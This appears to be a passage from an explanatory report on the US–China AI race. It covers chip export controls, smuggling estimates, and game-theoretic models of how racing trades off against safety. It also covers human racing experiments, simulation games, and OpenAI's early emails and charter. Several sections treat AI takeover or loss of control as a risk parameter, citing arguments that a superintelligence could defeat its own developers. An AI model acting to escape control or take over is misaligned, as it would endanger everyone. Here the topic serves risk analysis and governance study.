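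China's draft export rules would cover models trained on officially "important" data that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreigners could still use these models over the internet, and open-source models would get automatic licences. The restriction is small for now, but Beijing could later make the licences harder to get. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that several of the listed technologies, such as chip packaging, carry no such risk, and describes the draft as a copy of American leverage. It also suggests that Beijing may want to stop start-ups from moving abroad, as the AI company Manus did before Meta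 bought it.

By then American officials were trying to close a gap in their rules that barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips but apparently let them rent the chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips partly for this reason, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the limit prevents these companies from training one at an unlicensed site but still allows smaller jobs. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get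 a licence.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). If the bill became law, the restriction would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a president to trade away.

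This sequence resembles an arms race because each government tightens its control over what the other needs. Some moves clearly respond to the other side, such as China's mineral controls, which came ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Others have domestic causes as well, and the H200 decision loosened control. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), expected Washington to answer the October draft with restrictions of its own. The remote-access rule followed within five weeks, but it addressed a problem American officials had known about for years.

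### Competition over where to build

Because the United States controls the supply of chips, it can influence which countries get large data centres. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have done this openly by letting eighteen allies buy chips without limit, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could have expected refusals. Most other countries would have had a default quota of 790 million units of processing performance, or about 49,000 H100s at the conversion used above. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration refused to enforce the rule but kept the older licence requirement for most of the Middle East.

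The Gulf states have energy and money to invest, but they need American permission to get the chips. Their location is also a risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the worldwide build-out. A state that puts its compute abroad must worry about attacks on the site and about what the host government will do in a crisis.

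A great deal of compute will go to countries outside the United States, China and Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts large planned projects there totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. It expects China's share of world compute to rise from 11 to about 15 percent.

The November 2026 rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need licences, but exempted qualifying American companies, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. To host data centres, these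 governments increasingly have to choose how much to cooperate with one side against the other. Chinese suppliers could gain if American conditions become too burdensome, provided they have chips to spare.

### Whether denial slows a rival or spurs it on

The best evidence that denial works is how few chips China can make. Epoch AI compared the likely 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's.

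| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak performance of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. This output also depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip last year contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which the company had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best lithography machines,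 so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC.

The effects on Chinese models are less direct. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained that the service was slow, and the company acknowledged this. Moonshot now rents much of its compute overseas. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. However, this forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cut-off, and Moonshot is already looking for data centres in Europe.

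American companies have added to the delay caused by chip controls by getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This partly explains why Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation slows the refinement of existing models, the work behind smaller releases, while loss of compute affects pretraining, the long first stage that builds a new flagship's basic abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine.

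Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the volume in two ways, from cases of chips that went missing on the way to lawful buyers and from reports on dealers inside China. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute and about 3 percent of the world's. Its 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion.

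Even small amounts of smuggling may matter militarily. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they might be enough to develop targeting software. Export controls are therefore better suited to slowing a rival's attempt to build AGI than to keeping AI out of its weapons.

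There is also good evidence that denying China chips spurs it to develop its own. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's processors. The shortage of chips has also encouraged efficiency. Z.AI says that the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size.

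A shortage of chips may help explain why so many Chinese models are open-weight. A company that publishes its weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user itself. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* makes this argument about DeepSeek and Moonshot. American chips can then run Chinese models for customers around the world without anyone exporting chips to China. This spreads Chinese models but doesn't give their developers the compute to train their next models.

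After Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing obstructed sales of the H20 and the H200, at least initially. For the "spur" argument, this suggests that denial was not the only thing driving self-sufficiency. But by then Chinese leaders had good reason to think that the United States might cut them off again, so allowing sales could not undo the effect of the earlier bans. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* argues that American sales would make little difference to Huawei's expansion, and that restrictions on lithography tools and memory would limit it most. That fits Epoch AI's finding that a shortage of parts limits Huawei more than a shortage of customers.

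American controls appear to increase China's effort while holding down its output, probably until about 2030. Whether this benefits the United States on balance depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, as Brundage's forecast implies, China will face the decisive period with a small fraction of America's compute. If it takes 15 to 30 years, as Kreps estimates, China would have time to build a chip industry beyond the reach of those controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

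### What the price of compute does to safety

Export controls make compute more expensive for some developers than for others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager built a model of how such changes affect accidents. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, imagine developers who each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm everybody. For each developer,

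performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its capabilities grow. Safety means the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 corresponds to a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

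If the developers are identical, making compute more expensive for all of them reduces the risk only when θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A developer with a safety value of 9 has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles both kinds of spending when θ is 2, its safety value falls to about 6.4 and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same spending raises the safety value to about 10.7 and the chance to 91 percent. Cheap compute is therefore dangerous only if growing capability makes systems harder to secure faster than extra safety work can compensate. Nobody has measured θ for systems near AGI.

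Changing the price for only one developer has less obvious effects. A very large discount makes the race safe, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend on safety. A small discount can make the race more dangerous. If it goes to the more productive developer, that developer's advantage grows, and the weaker one may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that when θ is fairly high, helping the stronger developer is often better than helping the weaker one, but when θ is very high, helping neither is safest. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can also increase the risk.

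In the model, Buchanan's proposal that America should build a lead over China and use it to work on safety succeeds reliably only if the lead is so large that the follower is practically out of the race. The hardware figures suggest such a lead, but Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is close enough for both sides to feel pressure.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations exactly, so they checked their claims by computer at a finite number of settings. They also fixed the value of winning in advance and assumed that every developer knows the others' abilities. The most important simplification for export controls is that developers must accept a given price for compute. They can't build their own chip factories, smuggle chips, withhold rare earths or attack the leader's data centres.

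## When racing is the rational choice, and what it costs in safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager assumed that the developers in their model were already racing, but governments and companies first have to decide whether to race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this decision to a small game between two countries.

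### A choice between two speeds

Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The countries choose at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the smaller payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
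- x is the chance that a country at baseline pace comes first even though its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for instance through misuse, loss of control over the AI or conflict between great powers.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Two countries at baseline pace can then each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If one of them accelerates, its chance of coming first rises to 70 percent and its expected payoff becomes 7.6 minus c. Accelerating therefore pays if c is less than 1.6. In general, it pays against a slower rival when

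(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The table gives one country's expected payoff on either side of this line.

| What the countries do | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival holds back | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back, its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 6.6 instead of 6 by accelerating against a slow rival, and 5 instead of 3.4 by accelerating against a fast one, so it accelerates in either case. Each country ends up with 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

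Even in the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. It will face the shared danger anyway, and can at least improve its chance of coming first. With these numbers, holding back is better only if the probability that the rival also holds back is above 1.6 ÷ c, which is 53 percent when c is 3 and 16 percent when c is 10. Katja Grace is therefore right to doubt that even a selfish actor gains by going faster when the shared danger is large, provided the actor has some trust in its rival.

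Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and people who disagree about AGI are often disagreeing about one of them. The gap between A and B is very large if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive, but much smaller if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive. Theft and open-weight models narrow the gap further by giving the follower more. If B were 8 instead of 2, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. People also disagree about c. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable, which would reduce one part of c.

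### What repetition changes

Countries can revise their pace from year to year. In many games, this kind of repetition makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats now can expect to be punished later. If nobody knows when the game will end and the players care enough about the future, they can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. But if everybody knows which round is the last, both players will cheat in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

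AGI is unusual because it arrives only once and ends the game. Abraham and colleagues assume that it has the same chance of arriving in every round, which we can call h. They then consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. If we ignore any profits along the way, a cheating country improves its chance of coming first only if AGI arrives in the very round in which it cheats. Otherwise its rival catches up, the advantage disappears and the shared cost remains. Restraint is therefore stable if

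c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the same numbers as before, c only has to exceed 0.16 if the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, but it has to exceed 1.44 if the chance is 90 percent, which is almost as much as in the game without repetition. The threat of punishment becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because a cheater may win before anyone can respond. A government that expects AGI in 15 to 30 years can rely on this threat far more than one that expects it next year.

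In practice, a round lasts as long as a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and react. The faster it can do this, the less likely AGI is to arrive before it reacts, so good monitoring has the same effect as AGI being further away.

Countries also earn money from AI before AGI arrives, which can make restraint easier or harder. Suppose c is 1, which makes the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving per round. If the slower pace earned just 0.07 more per round than accelerating against a slow rival, neither country would want to accelerate first, even without the threat of punishment. If accelerating earned more, restraint would be harder to keep up. For companies, accelerating seems more likely to earn more, since the first to release a better model can usually sell it until the others catch up.

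Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single round in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

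Repeated interaction protects a country only if it can still punish a cheat in the next round. A wonder weapon or a first strike might remove that ability, so Abraham and colleagues' result is most reliable for periods when no breakthrough can disarm the loser. In both RAND papers, though, cooperation becomes easier as the shared danger grows.

### The case for treating the race as a stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence also imply a large danger to all sides. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if its developers lost control of it. An advantage that large would also require extremely rapid progress, which is when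 control is likely to be hardest. Rivals who understood the stakes might go to war to stop the project.

Victory might also be worth less than it seems. Even if the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect. In the RAND game, their arguments correspond to a higher c and a lower A.

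Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the 11 percent threshold depends entirely on the payoffs, which they chose as an illustration.

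Another example shows how a stag hunt can still end in a race. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build it, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If they put the chance of China building it at 5 percent, they would hold back.

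The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, contains a simpler version of the argument. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Whoever builds it has some chance, d, of losing control, and this disaster is k times as bad for everyone as winning is good for the winner. If winning is worth 1, building alone is worth

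(1 − d) − kd

This falls below zero, the value of a mutual pause, once d exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to the claim that a pause makes sense only for people who think the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. The formula shows that this claim is true only when k is very small.

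According to the post, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. The post concludes that, by the developers' own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible in principle. But even past the threshold, a mutual pause is stable only if each side trusts the other. In the next table, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9.

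| Chance of disaster | 5% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the other pauses | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.8 |
| Pause while the other builds | −1.4 | −1.96 | −2.6 |
| Pausing is best if the other pauses with a probability above | never best | 81% | 44% |

The required probability is (1 − d) ÷ (kd), which reaches 100 percent at the threshold, where d is 10 percent. A leader who accepts Amodei's lower figure and thinks disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good would therefore need to be certain that the other side will pause. If the same leader thought disaster was 99 times as bad, a 9 percent chance would be enough. The conclusion depends heavily on k, which is harder to estimate than it looks. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning very highly,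 which would make k smaller.

Fear of losing raises how confident a side must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required probability at a 20 percent chance of disaster rises from 44 to 62 percent. Two governments that are equally afraid of the technology may therefore still race if they are afraid enough of losing to each other. As the post notes, this fear doesn't change whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because that depends on what a side should do when its rival pauses.

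Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing racing with its alternatives. They argue that international cooperation, perhaps together with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits expected from racing at much lower risk. Racing would then be in nobody's interest, but only as long as those alternatives are available.

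### How much safety competitors give up

In these games, the danger of a race is fixed, but in practice it depends on which precautions the competitors drop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut precautions if each could choose its own level of safety.

In one model of an AI race, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ is small, a team can gain more from reducing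 safety than from being highly capable.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
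- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level s of μ/(ne), or complete safety if this is more than 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival winning, to 1, when it considers that as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, that chance is 50 percent, and with five such teams it is 80 percent.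 If the two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams cut more corners to compensate. With n teams and enmity e, a team's safety level is its capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at full enmity, that is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and because capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the higher of the two is two thirds on average. The winner's safety level is therefore one third on average, and the chance of disaster is two thirds.

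If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the best team and the second best matters. The best team can choose the highest safety level at which the runner-up won't undercut it, which is the gap divided by the enmity e, again capped at 1. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are one third apart on average, so at full enmity the chance of disaster is again two thirds.

| Chance of disaster with two teams and μ = 1 | Full enmity (e = 1) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
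|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each team knows only its own | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Everybody knows everybody's | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can compare themselves with their rivals on dozens of benchmarks. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge. At moderate enmity, public knowledge is safer, with a 42 percent chance of disaster compared with 56 percent for private knowledge.

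The effect of information also depends on whether it reveals a close race, which is dangerous, or a one-sided race, which is safer. At full enmity, a leader who learns that the runner-up is 0.1 behind chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one who learns that the gap is 0.8 chooses 0.8. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines the same trade-off between performance and safety. Abraham and colleagues list their research among studies of how changing what rivals know could promote cooperation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also mention that biological weapons are quite likely to infect whoever uses them, which some scholars think explains why states have rarely used them even though the treaty against them is weak. Danger to the developer can thus restrain it without help from its rivals.

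More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

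*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of the number of competitors in more detail. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though whoever achieves AGI can expect to lose more than it gains. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The same logic makes a country in the RAND game accelerate when it expects its rival to. It could also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

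Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. They make AGI safer when there are fewer companies than that, because the companies spend some of the money on precautions, and more dangerous when there are more. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that cheaper compute can likewise improve or reduce safety. Limits on computing power therefore don't always make AGI safer, even if a government can enforce them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company could slow its competitors down by committing to a slower pace, as long as they believed the commitment.

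### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the rivals as equals, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Suppose the United States would win 80 percent of the time if both sides built. With the LessWrong post's payoffs and a 5 percent chance of disaster, its expected payoff would be 0.12 from a race and zero from a mutual pause, so it would refuse even a pause it could verify perfectly. China would accept the pause because its expected payoff from a race would be −1.02.

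At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the United States and China would both prefer the pause. But the United States, as the leader, has more to lose by pausing alone, so it would have to be 56 percent sure that China would keep to the pause, while China would only have to be 24 percent sure of the United States. An agreement between unequal rivals may therefore have to give the stronger side more reassurance or compensate it in some other way.

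Disagreement about the danger can also sustain a race. Suppose American leaders put the chance of disaster at 20 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 5 percent. China would then build regardless of what the United States did. If American leaders knew this, they should build too, despite their fears, since they would expect −1.8 from building and −2.6 from holding back. One unconvinced rival is enough to keep the race going, and there is more likely to be one when more states and companies take part. Developers' public statements already differ. Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying only that it is "not zero".

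Abraham and colleagues leave out domestic politics almost entirely. They assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, but American companies make many of the important decisions themselves. A president also has to think about the next election, and a chief executive about investors, so a choice that is rational for a country may not be rational for the people who make it.

In the models, safety work always sets a team back, because any effort put into safety lowers the team's score or leaves less for speed. In practice, some safety work also helps a developer compete. An assistant that reliably follows instructions, for example, is both less dangerous and easier to sell. But a rival may see only a more capable AI system and speed up in response. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that speed can also backfire, if hasty development causes minor accidents and the public turns against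 AI. If x rose to 0.6, making the slower country more likely to win, holding back would be the best choice in their game whatever the rival did, though they consider this unlikely for AGI.

### How people behave in experiments and games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave, rather than the perfectly calculating players of a mathematical model. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

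The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but there was practically no difference. They also predicted that people who showed a greater taste for risk in a separate test would make more unsafe choices, but found no sign of this. They added the group with the 10 percent maximum later, and the paper gives contradictory results on whether people in it played more safely or less safely.

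The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the rules made a small amount of unsafe development attractive in every group. A player who chooses unsafe development once in nine rounds, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize instead of half. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In their simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

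The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, but this result was significant in only one of two versions of the full regression (p = 0.048). In the simpler regressions, the estimate had the opposite sign and wasn't significant. The results are better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another than that falling behind causes it.

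Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, players who always chose the unsafe option did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent's choices, and at 90 percent it was to start safe and then copy. These results fit the grim-trigger argument, in which restraint depends on how the other side will respond.

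The experiment doesn't test the danger that matters most in a stag hunt, a disaster for both players, because a setback hurt only the player who had won. The participants, 44 percent of them from South Africa, were members of the public playing for small sums, and government officials might behave differently.

Simulation games come closer to the decisions governments would face, though they are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually the United States, China and a large company from each. In each two-year turn, they make at most two policy moves and decide which AI research to fund, and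 they can keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice. At least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to.

In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever accepted, even though many players knew about the dangers and five of the sessions took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community that worries a great deal about AI risk.

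In a few sessions, the teams agreed to slow development or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Elections also often upset agreements, especially when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, because other teams could no longer rely on the previous president's promises. The games suggest that domestic politics can undo an agreement that both countries would otherwise want to keep.

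These findings rest mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that facilitators may have pushed the story in particular directions. Players also know that the session will soon end, so they have little reason to protect their reputation in the last turn. They don't suffer if their AI destroys the world in the game. Real leaders would have more to lose, which might make them more careful.

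Teams playing companies spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research.

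## Promises of benevolence and why rivals doubt them

The teams that urged safety on governments but neglected it themselves may have been insincere, or they may have cared about safety but found other spending more urgent. The other players could not tell which from what those teams said. Real developers and governments have the same problem judging their rivals, because almost anyone who seeks AGI gains from appearing to do so for the common good.

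### What a good reputation is worth

OpenAI's founders discussed these gains among themselves. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, sued the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman proposed a non-profit, so that the technology would belong to the world. A board of five would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious, and Altman suggested himself and four technology billionaires, including Musk, as its members.

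The founders wanted a good reputation mainly to help them recruit. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wrote of the launch announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The appeal seems to have been worth a lot of money. In February 2016 OpenAI's standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman reported that a researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was very close to accepting, despite worries about the pay cut. OpenAI also competed on pay. When Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make counteroffers, the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

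A good reputation helped less with raising capital. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024), but its leaders had concluded that building AGI would require billions of dollars a year. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that some people were willing to donate but that the appetite for investing was very large.

In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence, Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a non-profit, put more work into safety and give governments advice they could trust, since governments often distrusted what companies told them. He may have been sincere, because an honest charity needs a good name too, and he also wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. But he was writing to Musk, whose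 support OpenAI wanted.

The greatest benefit of seeming benevolent is that a state's rivals may not try to stop it. A state that plans to dominate its rivals needs that benefit at least as much as one that doesn't.

### OpenAI's promises and conduct

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its main duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or concentrate power too much. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But the charter also contains a reason to race, since OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society.

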